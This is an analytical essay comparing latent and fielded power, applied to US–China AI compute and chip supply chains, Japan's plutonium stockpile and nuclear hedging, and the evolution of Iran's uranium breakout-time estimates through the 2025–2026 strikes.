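# Latent and fielded AI power: how to judge the balance between states

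## What latent and fielded power mean, for bombs and for AI

Latent AI power is the resources that a state could turn into usable artificial intelligence but has not yet: electricity, chip factories, chips, data centers, and engineers. Fielded capability is the AI that the state has in working use now, or could use without building anything further. Long before AI, strategists made the same distinction between an economy and the army it could pay for, and later between a civilian nuclear industry and a bomb. Latent power and fielded capability can differ greatly, so an analyst who looks at only one may badly misjudge a rival.

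The United States and China are the obvious example. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points on Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by human votes. On the usual chess formula, that lead means winning about 56 votes in 100. It is also a lead of 2.7 percent, but the percentage means little because ratings of this kind have no natural zero. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the performance gap between the two countries has "effectively closed." Yet *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs, finds that since 2022 some 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The two states are nearly level in model performance, but the United States is about seven times ahead in computing power.

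Some of the puzzle comes from the choice of test. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. The Stanford report itself cites research suggesting that developers can tune their models to Arena. But a better test would not resolve the puzzle, because a score measures the answers of one copy of a model, and chips determine, among other things, how many copies can run at once.

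### Wealth and armies

In *Wealth and Power*, a chapter of *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*, the political scientist John Mearsheimer (2001) divides a state's power into latent and military power. Latent power consists of "the socio-economic ingredients that go into building military power," chiefly wealth and population. Military power consists of the army and the air and naval forces that support it. Mearsheimer counts only military power as a state's effective power. Japan in 2001 had a large, rich economy but a small military, so he did not rank it among the great powers.

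Mearsheimer measures latent power by wealth alone, arguing that wealth already reflects population because only a large population can produce great wealth. The measure has to capture "mobilizable" wealth, the part a state can spend on forces, and command of the newest industries. Gross national product can miss both. Britain and Russia had similar national products through the nineteenth century, but Russia had far less industry, and its peasants ate much of what they grew. For 1816 to 1960, Mearsheimer therefore combines iron and steel output with energy consumption, weighted equally. After 1960 he switches to national product, partly because steel was about to lose its importance in the leading economies, which shows that a good indicator of latent power can become outdated within a generation.

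Even a good measure of wealth is a poor guide to military power, he argues, because states convert different shares of their wealth into forces, do so with different efficiency, and buy different kinds of forces. Between 1840 and 1860, Britain held close to 70 percent of the wealth of Europe's great powers, while France, in second place, never held more than 16 percent. Despite this lead, Britain kept a small army. Spending more on it would have bought little, because a large army would have been hard to land on the Continent and unnecessary for defending an island. Much of Britain's military spending went to its navy. Efficiency matters most in long wars. In the Second World War, the Soviet Union built far more tanks and guns than Germany did, with a smaller economy.

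Mearsheimer also argues from alliances. The United States was much richer than the Soviet Union after 1945, yet Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Japan all sided with the Americans. If wealth were power, he reasons, they should have joined the weaker Soviet side. This evidence is less convincing than the rest because it depends on the assumption that states ally against whoever is strongest. If they ally against whoever threatens them most, the alliances of the 1950s don't show how to measure strength.

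Britain could have raised a large army but saw no point in it, while Germany tried to convert everything it had into fielded power and got less for it. A simple count of forces would not show this difference, but a neighbor deciding how much to worry should treat the two countries' gaps between latent and fielded power very differently.

### Latency, hedging and the nuclear threshold

Nuclear analysts have had to think more carefully about what a state intends, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a weapon. In *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Levite and Dalton (2026) complain that writers in the field often use the key terms interchangeably, and they offer definitions to distinguish them.

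Levite and Dalton define nuclear latency as the unintended build-up of advanced nuclear capabilities through peaceful or other military programs, with no plan to create a weapons option. Nuclear hedging is deliberate. A hedging state develops the capabilities it would need to build weapons but holds back for the time being. A threshold state has gone further and could have a first device ready about three to six months after its leaders decided to build one. Beyond the threshold, a state is said to be "a screwdriver's turn away" when it has the fissile cores and other components and could assemble them in hours or days. Levite and Dalton place India and Pakistan in this last category in the 1990s.

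Other authors use "latency" for the equipment alone. Alvin Chew's *Nuclear Latency is Not Nuclear Proliferation* (RSIS, 2026) counts any country as latent if it has the expertise and infrastructure for enrichment. That includes Argentina, Brazil, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, none of which, Chew says, intends to build a bomb.

Outsiders can check the broad usage, because they can see a plant but would have to guess at a motive. Levite and Dalton's narrower terms are more useful to a government that must decide how to respond, but they are not entirely consistent. They define a threshold state by its means and the time it would need, but a few paragraphs later they list an intention to become a threshold state among the features that all such states share. A country that could build a device in four months but doesn't want to would meet the definition but lack one of the listed features.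 "Nuclear latency" is best kept for their narrow sense, where nobody planned the option. "Latent power" is the wider term and covers unused resources regardless of what the state intends to do with them.

### From electricity to models in use

Several kinds of asset lie between a power station and a working AI system, and a state can have plenty of one but not enough of the next.

Chip factories and data centers run on electricity. One AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts a data center's total draw at roughly twice that of its chips. A million chips therefore need about two gigawatts, and any that the grid cannot power will sit unused.

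*How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes three stages of production. Designers such as Nvidia spend a year or longer on a blueprint. A chip factory, or fab, prints it onto silicon wafers in hundreds of steps. Packaging plants then cut up the wafers and mount each processor beside its high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that an advanced AI chip needs to be useful. Nearly all the world's leading AI chips pass through one company, TSMC of Taiwan, which depends on lithography machines made only by ASML in the Netherlands.

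Chips supply compute, the computing power used to train and run models. The five largest AI chip designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025.

Data centers give those chips power, cooling and the fast connections that let thousands of them work on one job. The number of chips sold is higher than the number in use, because installation can take weeks or months after delivery. The companies that use chips also may not own them. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of the computing power they used.

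Engineers work at several points in the sequence. They design the chips, keep the fabs running, and turn compute into models inside AI companies. In its longer study of chip making in China, IAPS lists talent and know-how separately from explicit knowledge, which a country can license, reverse-engineer or steal. Engineers also use a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that most of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than to the final training of its models.

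The engineers produce a trained model, which is essentially a very large file of numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers by passing huge quantities of text and other data through the model, comparing the output with what it should have been, adjusting the parameters slightly, and repeating. This can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and then it is over. Running the model, called inference, uses the parameters to produce an answer without changing them. Each answer takes very little computation compared with training, but inference continues for as long as people use the model, since every user and every task needs chip time. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and about half to run inference for around a billion users.

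The last layer, models in use, therefore depends on the layers below for a trained model, which determines skill, and working chips, which determine how many copies run and how fast. Two states can have equally skilled models while one runs several times as many copies. American data centers serve customers all over the world, and Google uses some of its chips to choose advertisements, so the United States does not necessarily have seven times China's fielded capability. A government would want to know how much of the compute on its soil is, in Mearsheimer's word, mobilizable.

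The same asset can be fielded at one layer and latent at another. A finished chip is the fielded product of a fab, but until somebody installs it, it is part of a state's latent ability to run models. A trained model counts as fielded if the state has available chips to run it on, because nothing remains to be built, and as latent if the state lacks those chips.

### Counting chips

Chips vary so much that a plain count of them is close to useless. Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, after a chip that Nvidia brought out in 2022. The conversion compares the peak rate at which each chip can perform operations on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that AI tolerates well:

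H100-equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's peak rate ÷ the H100's peak rate)

Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many such operations as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

The H100-equivalent measures a chip's maximum arithmetic speed. Running a model also depends on how quickly memory can feed the processor and how quickly chips can pass data to one another, neither of which the unit measures. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that on an index that includes both, the world's capacity to run AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks step by step, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute grew 2.6-fold. A comparison in H100-equivalents will overstate the AI capacity of a state whose chips are strong in arithmetic and weak in memory.

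### Conversion time and bottlenecks

Conversion time runs from a decision to use latent resources until the resulting capability is in use. For AI, it depends mostly on where a state starts. If a state starts with a working fab, the processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) leave the wafer line about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and packaging follows about 8 weeks before shipment. Installation then adds weeks or months, and training a new model adds weeks more. A state that already has the chips installed only has to train the model, and if it has the model too, it only has to switch the chips over from other work. The times for steps that must happen in sequence add up, but steps that can happen at the same time, such as building a data center while a fab makes its chips, take only as long as the slowest.

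It can be hard to tell when the clock starts. Levite and Dalton point out that nuclear work sometimes goes ahead before a formal decision, or without one, and that leaders have good reason to deceive outsiders about what they have decided.

Conversion time is harder to define for AI than for nuclear weapons. A state crosses the nuclear threshold when it builds its first device, which is a momentous change. Rival AI powers already run models, so conversion gives them more models or better ones, and a conversion time means little without a stated increase in number or quality. Doubling the number of copies in use and matching a rival's best model are different projects that may face different obstacles.

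The obstacle that sets the pace is the bottleneck, the scarcest input. When a product needs several inputs in fixed proportions, output equals the smallest of the amounts that each input would allow:

output = min (x₁/a₁, x₂/a₂, …)

where x is the available quantity of each input and a is the quantity that one unit of the product requires. AI chips in 2025 came close to this textbook case. The four largest designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging capacity and of its high-bandwidth memory, Epoch AI estimates, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor dies. Had the makers of phones and computers given up their share, there would have been dies for roughly eight times as many AI chips. Packaging and memory would have allowed perhaps a tenth more. Anyone judging latent power by the number of advanced wafers would have been wrong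 by a wide margin.

The scarcest input also changes quickly. Epoch AI found from data on chip components that packaging was the first big constraint, from late 2024 into early 2025. By the end of 2025, the main constraint was probably memory.

The usual bottleneck for nuclear weapons is fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium at a weapon's core. It is also easier to observe and count than a warhead design. Breakout time, the estimated time a state would need to produce enough fissile material for one weapon, is therefore a popular measure. Levite and Dalton accept this reasoning but warn that the measure can badly mislead, because a usable weapon also requires a warhead, a delivery vehicle and a military that can handle both.

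With these terms it becomes possible to compare cases as unlike as a stock of plutonium and a half-finished data center, by asking the same four questions of each:

- What was latent?
- What was fielded?
- How long did conversion take?
- What stopped it or slowed it?

The last one calls for the most judgment. A state may lack an input, its own leaders may hold it back, as Victorian Britain's did, or another government may. By the mid-1980s, Mearsheimer notes, Japan was about as wealthy as the Soviet Union, but it still lacked a great power's armed forces because the United States, which kept troops there, would not allow them.

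## Japan's plutonium and its nuclear option

Japan has no nuclear weapons, but it owns far more separated plutonium than any other state without them. Separated plutonium has been chemically extracted from spent reactor fuel at a reprocessing plant. Japan's Cabinet Office, in *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), puts the stock at 44.4 metric tons at the end of 2025, with 21.7 tons in Britain, 12.8 in France and 9.9 in Japan.

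Japan's official position is that all of its plutonium is for reactor fuel. It planned to reuse the plutonium in its own reactors, and its utilities paid British and French plants to do much of the reprocessing. Japan's own large reprocessing plant, at Rokkasho in the north, is still unfinished after repeated postponements, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026). Japan separated no plutonium in 2024 or 2025 and burned none, and the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) expected no change before April 2026. The amount inside the country still rose from 8.6 to 9.9 tons in 2025, because a French plant made 1.3 tons into fuel for two reactors at Takahama and shipped it to Japan. Estimates of about eight tons in Japan are therefore out of date.

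Japan can also enrich uranium, and it builds satellite rockets that share technology with ballistic missiles. The Korea Economic Institute's *How the War in Iran Reshapes South Korea and Japan's Nuclear Strategy* (2026) lists both, along with fighter aircraft that could carry a bomb, among the assets of a deliberate hedger.

### Why the stockpile is not an arsenal

The same article wrongly describes the plutonium as weapons-grade. Weapons-grade plutonium is conventionally at least 93 percent plutonium-239, an isotope that fissions readily. In the Cabinet Office's tables, plutonium-239 and plutonium-241 together make up only about 66 percent of the stock. Most of the rest is plutonium-240, which emits neutrons spontaneously and can start the chain reaction too early, making a bomb fizzle. Reactor-grade plutonium doesn't rule out a weapon, but it makes one harder to design and less predictable.

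For that reason the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, applies the same yardstick to both grades. It counts eight kilograms as the approximate amount at which it can no longer exclude the possibility of a nuclear explosive. The division is easy:

- whole stock: 44,392 kg ÷ 8 kg ≈ 5,500 weapons
- stock in Japan: 9,911 kg ÷ 8 kg ≈ 1,240 weapons

By this arithmetic, the Takahama delivery gave Japan 160 extra bombs, although it was only a power company receiving fuel. Japan's spent fuel contains another 201 tons of unseparated plutonium, enough for 25,000 more bombs.

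Before any of it became a weapon, Japan would have to:

- take the material out of IAEA safeguards, either openly or by deceiving the inspectors, and manage without the 34.5 tons in Europe unless Britain and France agreed to send it
- extract the plutonium from the mixed uranium-plutonium fuel and powder that hold most of the domestic stock, and turn it into metal
- design and build a warhead, and perhaps test it
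- fit the warhead to an aircraft or a missile, which must bring it back through the atmosphere intact, as a satellite launcher need not
- train forces to handle the weapons and protect them from a first strike

Diverting plutonium secretly would be difficult. Hughes (2007) points out in *Why Japan Will Not Go Nuclear (Yet)* that because so many organizations take part in Japan's nuclear energy program, the public would probably learn of a diversion.

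Estimates of how long Japan would need to build a nuclear weapon vary widely. In 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought Japan could have a crude device within a year. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (Fuhrmann 2024) cites that assessment alongside other analysts' estimates of two years and of less than six months. Siegfried Hecker, a plutonium metallurgist and former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told the Korea Economic Institute that Japan could assemble a uranium weapon in six months to a year but might need up to two years for a plutonium one.

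If Hecker is right, Japan's quickest route to a bomb would not use its plutonium stockpile. Japan already has plenty of plutonium, so counting it is like counting processor dies in 2025, when they were also abundant.

Albessard (2022), in *Japan's nuclear latency*, a study for the French military research institute IRSEM, reports that analysts have often put Japan's breakout time at six months to a year. The term "breakout time" is odd here because Japan already has the fissile material, so the estimate must cover the remaining steps. All these figures are judgments about how long a first device would take, and nobody has started such a project. Japan would need longer to build a force that could survive an attack, for example by putting weapons on submarines. On most of the estimates, Japan also falls short of Levite and Dalton's nuclear threshold.

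### A hedge or a habit

In their 2013 chapter *Japan's Nuclear Hedge*, Samuels and Schoff argue that Japan has kept this option on purpose. They say Tokyo repeatedly asks the United States to confirm that it would use nuclear weapons in Japan's defense, while maintaining the industrial base for a program of its own. They cite Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi's 1957 instruction to government lawyers to declare that the constitution permits nuclear weapons for self-defense. They also cite a 1969 study in which the Foreign Ministry said Japan would "keep the economic and technical potential for the production of nuclear weapons" whether or not it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bars most states from having nuclear weapons. Eisaku Sato, the prime minister who announced Japan's non-nuclear principles in 1967, privately called them "nonsense."

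Hughes agrees that Japanese leaders have preserved the legal option to build nuclear weapons, but concludes that they never implemented hedging as a coherent national strategy. When North Korea's missiles and the end of the Cold War made Japan less secure, its leaders tried to strengthen the arms control treaties and the American guarantee. Japan ratified the nuclear test ban in 1997 and agreed to stricter inspections in 1998, which made it harder to change course later. The historian Akira Kurosaki, whose work Albessard discusses, attributes the surviving capability partly to inertia among Japan's nuclear officials and scientists.

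The documents are good evidence of what some politicians and officials wanted, but weaker evidence of why Japan built what it did. The location of the plutonium supports Hughes's view, because a government hoarding it for an emergency is unlikely to have left more than three quarters of it in Europe. The lack of any known warhead work doesn't settle the question, since a government that was hedging carefully would avoid such work too.

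Albessard leaves the question of intention to historians. Japan has the capability, and Albessard argues that Tokyo cultivates the ambiguity around it to make China and North Korea more cautious and to make Washington strengthen its guarantees. The ambiguity can have these effects even if Japan developed the capability unintentionally.

In 2026 the government began to reconsider part of its declared restraint. The three non-nuclear principles commit Japan not to possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country. In July, Defense Minister Shinjiro Koizumi said that Japan could not avoid discussing nuclear weapons (Johnson, 2026, *Japan 'cannot avoid' nuclear weapons debate, defense chief Koizumi says*). Seven months earlier, an official advising Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi on security had caused an uproar by saying, as a personal opinion, that Japan should have nuclear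 weapons. In an Asahi Shimbun poll in April, however, 75 percent of respondents wanted to keep the principles and 21 percent wanted to revise them.

Takaichi told parliament in October that the government still upheld the three non-nuclear principles but that there was room to discuss their wording in its new security documents, according to *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Three weeks later, Kyodo News reported that the leading option was to keep all three principles but let nuclear weapons into Japan in an emergency, as cited in Xinhua's *Japan mulls allowing nuclear weapons entry in emergencies in security policy review* (2026). The government may also delete a reference to the principles from its arms export rules, according to an Asahi report summarized in Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference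 to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026). The government plans to finish the security documents by the end of the year.

None of the reported changes would let Japan possess or produce nuclear weapons. Any weapons brought in under the exception would presumably be American, so Japan could host an ally's fielded weapons without being any closer to building its own. This would have some precedent, since Samuels and Schoff write that Japanese governments chose for decades to ignore the possibility that visiting American ships and aircraft carried nuclear weapons.

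### What an unbuilt weapon buys

In March 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned that his country would build nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. Yugoslavia had reactors and a small reprocessing facility but no bomb. Fuhrmann opens with this episode and then tries to work out when such a threat might succeed.

Fuhrmann describes three ways a state that can build a bomb may deter its rivals. In deterrence by proliferation, it threatens to build one, which its rivals would dislike even if it never used it. In deterrence by delayed attack, it threatens to build one and use it before the war is over. In deterrence by doubt, it leaves its rivals unsure whether it already has one.

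All of them face the same three obstacles. The first is delay. An attacker may not think far enough ahead to see the danger, may expect to win before the bomb is ready, or may care less about a penalty that is two years away. After seizing Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a crash program and hoped for a weapon by April 1991, but it had lost the war by the end of February. The second is that a state that builds a bomb risks sanctions and the loss of allies, so its rivals may think it is bluffing. The third is that the preparations may provoke an attack or an arms race.

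Fuhrmann's remedies are working enrichment or reprocessing plants that rivals know about, a dispute with high stakes, and visible restraint. The reasoning is easier to follow in symbols, which Fuhrmann doesn't use. A challenger holds back if

(p − q) × δᵗ × C > B

where B is what it would gain by attacking, C is the cost of the punishment, t is the delay in years, and δ is a number below one by which it discounts each year of delay. The chance of punishment after an attack is p, and q is the chance that the same thing happens even if it leaves the defender alone.

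Enrichment and reprocessing plants shorten t and raise p, because a rival has less time to stop the program with sanctions or bombs. High stakes also raise p, since a state fighting for survival will accept losses it would not accept over a minor incident. Restraint lowers q. If a state is going to build the bomb regardless, p and q are nearly equal, the left side shrinks toward zero, and the threat to build deters nobody. Restraint matters less for a threat of nuclear attack, since few states expect one if they keep the peace, and restraint undermines deterrence by doubt.

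It also matters that the program is active. In the early 1980s Belgium could perhaps have built a bomb sooner than Argentina. But Belgium had closed its reprocessing plant in 1974, while Argentina was working on fissile material, and other governments worried about Argentina instead.

Japan meets the conditions fairly well. It has the technology and accepts inspections. An invasion would certainly raise the stakes enough, though a brief Russian intrusion into its airspace in 2006 did not. Fuhrmann uses Japan to illustrate delayed attack and suggests that China and North Korea might be wise to treat Japan as nuclear-armed.

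The Japanese defense official Takuya Kubo doubted this kind of reasoning in 1971. As Samuels and Schoff recount, he argued that Japan was too small and densely populated to gain from a nuclear exchange, so its enemies were unlikely to believe it would use nuclear weapons. By his argument, a threat to use a bomb finished a year into the war would not be credible either. A threat merely to build one is more credible. Hecker thinks a potential Japanese program alarms China more than almost anything else.

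### Whether latency deters

*Influence Without Arms* (Fuhrmann 2024), a talk on the book that contains the theory, describes a database of about 250 enrichment and reprocessing sites in 33 countries. One test uses United Nations votes to measure how similar foreign policies were within pairs of rival states from 1946 to 2010. Fuhrmann matches or weights the pairs to make them comparable, then estimates a difference in differences: the change in a pair's agreement after one rival acquires the technology, minus the change over the same years in similar pairs where neither did.

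When the newly latent state showed restraint, the rivals' policies moved 8 to 12 percent closer for at least six years. When it was racing for a bomb, they moved 10 to 32 percent further apart.

In *Reaping Rewards* (2024), the book's statistical chapter, Fuhrmann also examines fatal military disputes, international crises and US troop deployments. The talk gives the direction of several results but not their size. Restrained latent states had fewer crises, and those allied with the United States eventually received more American troops. States racing for a bomb deterred conflict much less reliably and faced a significant risk of preventive attack.

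The voting result has the clearest numbers, but it bears only indirectly on whether anyone attacks. A difference-in-differences design removes fixed differences between pairs, but not changes that coincide. A government mending relations with a rival may restrain its nuclear program for that reason, and the improved relations could then explain the votes. The troop result has a similar weakness. Fuhrmann thinks the United States sends troops to reassure allies that are getting close to a bomb, but a growing threat could lead an ally to expand its nuclear program and the United States to send troops at the same time.

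Other studies of armed conflict disagree. In 2015, Fuhrmann and Tkach found that states with nuclear latency were less likely to be targets. In 2017, Mehta and Whitlark used a different design, with violent disputes as the outcome, and found no significant relationship. They concluded that "latency by itself provides few security benefits," which Fuhrmann quotes.

Fuhrmann's later results suggest a way to reconcile the two. If latency helps restrained states and harms those racing for a bomb, a study that pools both groups could easily find no effect. But this explanation depends on classifying the programs correctly. In the talk, Fuhrmann concedes that the statistics are based on what the latent state was doing, while the theory depends on what its rivals believed, and that officials within one government can interpret the same program differently. For this reason, Fuhrmann treats the statistics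 as secondary to the case studies.

There is also evidence that latency can invite attack. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered striking a rival's nuclear plants. These cases show that the danger is real, but without a comparison group they can't show that latent states face more conflict overall. The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz expected latent rivals to race to arm first. The Korea Economic Institute article rejects latency on the basis of the recent war in Iran, which is a lot to conclude from one case.

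The evidence that nuclear latency brings modest benefits, such as fewer crises and a more attentive ally, is better than the evidence that it protects a state in a major war. Fuhrmann thinks latency helps against an invasion that could quickly topple a government only if the state is within days of a bomb. Japan could get that close only by making plutonium metal and preparing a warhead, which would give its neighbors good reason to stop believing in its restraint.

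## Iran and the measurement of breakout time

Iran went much further toward a bomb than Japan has. By May 2025, American military intelligence thought Iran would need "probably less than one week" to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). A month later Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and in February 2026 they attacked again on a much larger scale. Breakout time, the time needed to make that much uranium, had for a decade been the usual public measure of how dangerous Iran's program was. It tracked the uranium fairly well but reflected little of the rest of the program.

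### How analysts estimate it

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors typically need less than 5 percent, and weapons about 90 percent. Iran raises the share by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in centrifuges, each of which separates the isotopes slightly and passes the gas to the next. Estimating breakout time requires knowing the size of the existing stock, its enrichment level, and the capacity of the centrifuges. The target is the IAEA's figure for one weapon, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or about 28 kilograms of uranium at 90 percent.

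Engineers express centrifuge capacity in separative work units. The work needed to split a feed into product and waste is

work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. If a plant starts with natural uranium and its waste is 0.3 percent uranium-235, enriching enough uranium for one weapon takes about 5,400 separative work units.

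The nuclear agreement of 2015 allowed Iran 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1, and 300 kilograms of gas enriched to 3.67 percent. An IR-1 does roughly 0.9 units of work a year, so the permitted machines could do about 4,550 a year. Producing the permitted stock had already taken about 900 of the 5,400 units. The other 4,500 would take about a year, which is the breakout time the Obama administration gave for the deal.

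If the same machines start with uranium enriched to 60 percent and leave waste enriched to 20 percent, one weapon takes about 60 units, or five days of work. Nearly all the effort goes into the early stages, when the centrifuges must process large amounts of unwanted uranium-238. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), enriching uranium to 20 percent takes about 90 percent of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

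In practice, analysts estimating breakout time have to guess how quickly Iran could rearrange its centrifuges, how many would break, and how much uranium it would waste. The older IR-1 centrifuge has a long public record, and the United States reportedly runs some IR-1s to test its assumptions. Iran's newer machines are much less well documented.

### A decade of estimates

President Trump took the United States out of the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the next year. In April 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 percent. CSIS's *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* singled out this enrichment and the newer centrifuges because Iran would keep the knowledge it gained even if it shipped the uranium abroad. In 2023 a Pentagon official told Congress that Iran could make the fissile material for a bomb in "about 12 days," as reported in Reuters'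 *Iran can make fissile material for a bomb 'in about 12 days'* (2023).

| Date | Uranium for one weapon | Building the weapon | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the interim deal of 2013 | 2–3 months | – | Arms Control Association |
| 2015 agreement | at least 1 year | 1 year | Congressional Research Service |
| June 2020 | 3–6 months | about 1 year (former US officials) | Arms Control Association |
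| 2021 | a couple of months | – | CSIS |
| March–April 2022 | as little as 1 week | about 1 year | Congressional Research Service |
| February 2023 | about 12 days | – | Reuters |
| May 2025 | probably under 1 week | – | Congressional Research Service |

The American estimates assumed that Iran could make the uranium and prepare the rest of the weapon at the same time, so the slower job determined how soon it could have a bomb. In 2015 each job would have taken a year, so a bomb was a year away. In 2022 breakout time, the time needed to make the uranium, had fallen some fiftyfold to a week, but a bomb was still about a year away because the rest of the weapon would take that long.

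The fall in breakout time did matter, though, because it left other states less time to respond. Inspectors can watch an enrichment plant, but a workshop shaping uranium metal is much easier to hide. A state that needs a year to enrich its uranium gives a year's warning, while one that needs a week might finish and move the material before anyone agreed on a response.

After 2022 the estimates of breakout time could hardly get any shorter, so they were no longer very informative. Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing, and by November 2024 American intelligence thought it would be enough for more than a dozen weapons if enriched further.

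### What the number leaves out

Levite and Dalton break a threshold capability into five attributes. Before the strikes of June 2025, Iran was at a different stage in each:

- Fissile material. Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium at up to 60 percent. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or ten weapons' worth at 25 kilograms each.
- Weaponization, meaning the design and construction of a warhead around the core. IAEA reports indicated that Iran lacked a viable design and a suitable detonation system, and it may have had too little practice with uranium metal.
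- Delivery. Iran had plenty of missiles, but a warhead has to be small and light enough for one to carry.
- Militarization: the units, procedures and command arrangements for moving, protecting and firing the weapons. Levite and Dalton expect some of this to be embryonic or missing in a typical threshold state.
- Policy and strategy, meaning a plan for holding the option, protecting it and getting something for it. Iran certainly tried to use its option as a threat, but its supreme leader had not authorized a return to the weapons program he suspended in 2003.

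Breakout time covers only the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Estimates usually assume that the state would use its declared plants, but the US government thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. A single untested bomb would also be a poor deterrent, and a state that wanted several would need more uranium and more time.

Estimates of breakout time can also be too long. Brewer (2026), in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, notes that Iran could have used its 60 percent uranium directly in a crude device. Its breakout time for such a device was already zero.

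Whether Iran counted as a threshold state depended on which estimate was used. On Levite and Dalton's scale, a state more than six months from a device is only hedging. In April 2022 the State Department estimated that Iran needed about a year, which would make it a hedger. Eleven months later General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, told Congress that Iran needed "several months," which would put it at or near the threshold. Milley did not explain the assumptions behind his estimate, so it's hard to know whether Iran had advanced or the assumptions had changed.

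### Why analysts count uranium anyway

Fissile material is the usual bottleneck in a nuclear weapons program and the easiest part to count. Institutions also encourage the focus on it. The IAEA's routine mandate covers nuclear material, and no international body has a standing mandate to inspect warhead design or missile work. The 2015 negotiators also needed something they could bargain over in public. They could negotiate limits on centrifuges and enriched uranium in terms of months of breakout time, but they had no comparable way to bargain over what Iranian physicists knew.

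The other attributes leave more room for judgment, and Levite and Dalton describe how people inside and outside a program tend to misjudge them. Insiders' errors mostly make the bomb look closer than it is. Insiders know what the program has, but they have never built a bomb, so they may underestimate how hard it is to make all the parts work together. They may also not know that a foreign service is sabotaging their equipment. Some have reason to please their superiors, as when Iraqi scientists promised Saddam Hussein a pace of progress that was technically impossible.

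Foreign experts usually come from states that already have nuclear weapons, and they judge by the standards of their own programs, which may be decades old. If they assume that every state wants a safe and reliable warhead, they will overestimate how long a state would need to build a crude one. They may also overrate the effect of sabotage, which again makes their estimates too long. Outsiders who habitually assume the worst make estimates that are too short, so outsiders' bias is less predictable than insiders'.

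Iran gave outsiders good reason to worry about the first error. American estimates assumed an implosion device, in which explosives squeeze the core evenly from all sides. Brewer writes that Iran reportedly began to explore cruder designs, presumably faster to build, in late 2024 or early 2025.

### From asset to target

For the first six months after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, Iran seems to have thought its position was working. Its allies fired on American troops and on shipping, and Washington responded slowly. The United States twice persuaded its European partners not to censure Iran at the IAEA, partly because it feared Iran would expand its program. The head of Iran's atomic energy organization said on television that the country had achieved deterrence without breaking any rules.

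In April 2024, after Israel bombed the Iranian consulate in Syria, Iran fired more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel. While Iran waited for Israel's response, a commander responsible for guarding Iran's nuclear sites warned that an attack on them could lead the country to reconsider its nuclear doctrine. Israel hit air defenses near a nuclear site but did not strike the site itself. Iranian officials may well have concluded that the threat had worked.

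By the end of 2024 Israel had crippled Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally, and destroyed Iran's best air defense systems and much of its capacity to make missile fuel. Iran made fewer nuclear threats as the danger grew, which Brewer takes as a sign that its leaders now thought the threats invited attack. Meanwhile Iranian scientists had begun computer modeling, metallurgy and explosives research that would be useful for a weapon. American and Israeli intelligence noticed this around March 2024. They didn't think Iran had decided to build a bomb, but that July American intelligence dropped its standard statement that Iran was not doing the key work needed to build one.

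Israel struck Iran on June 13, 2025, and the United States soon joined. In twelve days they destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating (Murphy, *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, 2026). The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that Iran lost the use of nearly 22,000 centrifuges (Iran International, *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*, 2025). The institute also counted 19 senior nuclear scientists killed by Israel (Washington Free Beacon, *'This Time the Israeli Effort Is Different'*).

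The war that began in February 2026 went far beyond the nuclear program, and Brewer says its aims included toppling the government. According to an analysis by the same institute in The Jerusalem Post, the nuclear strikes concentrated on sites for making weapons and did little new damage to the ruined enrichment plants. Much of the public damage assessment comes from this institute, which worked partly from satellite images, and inspectors have not been able to check it on the ground.

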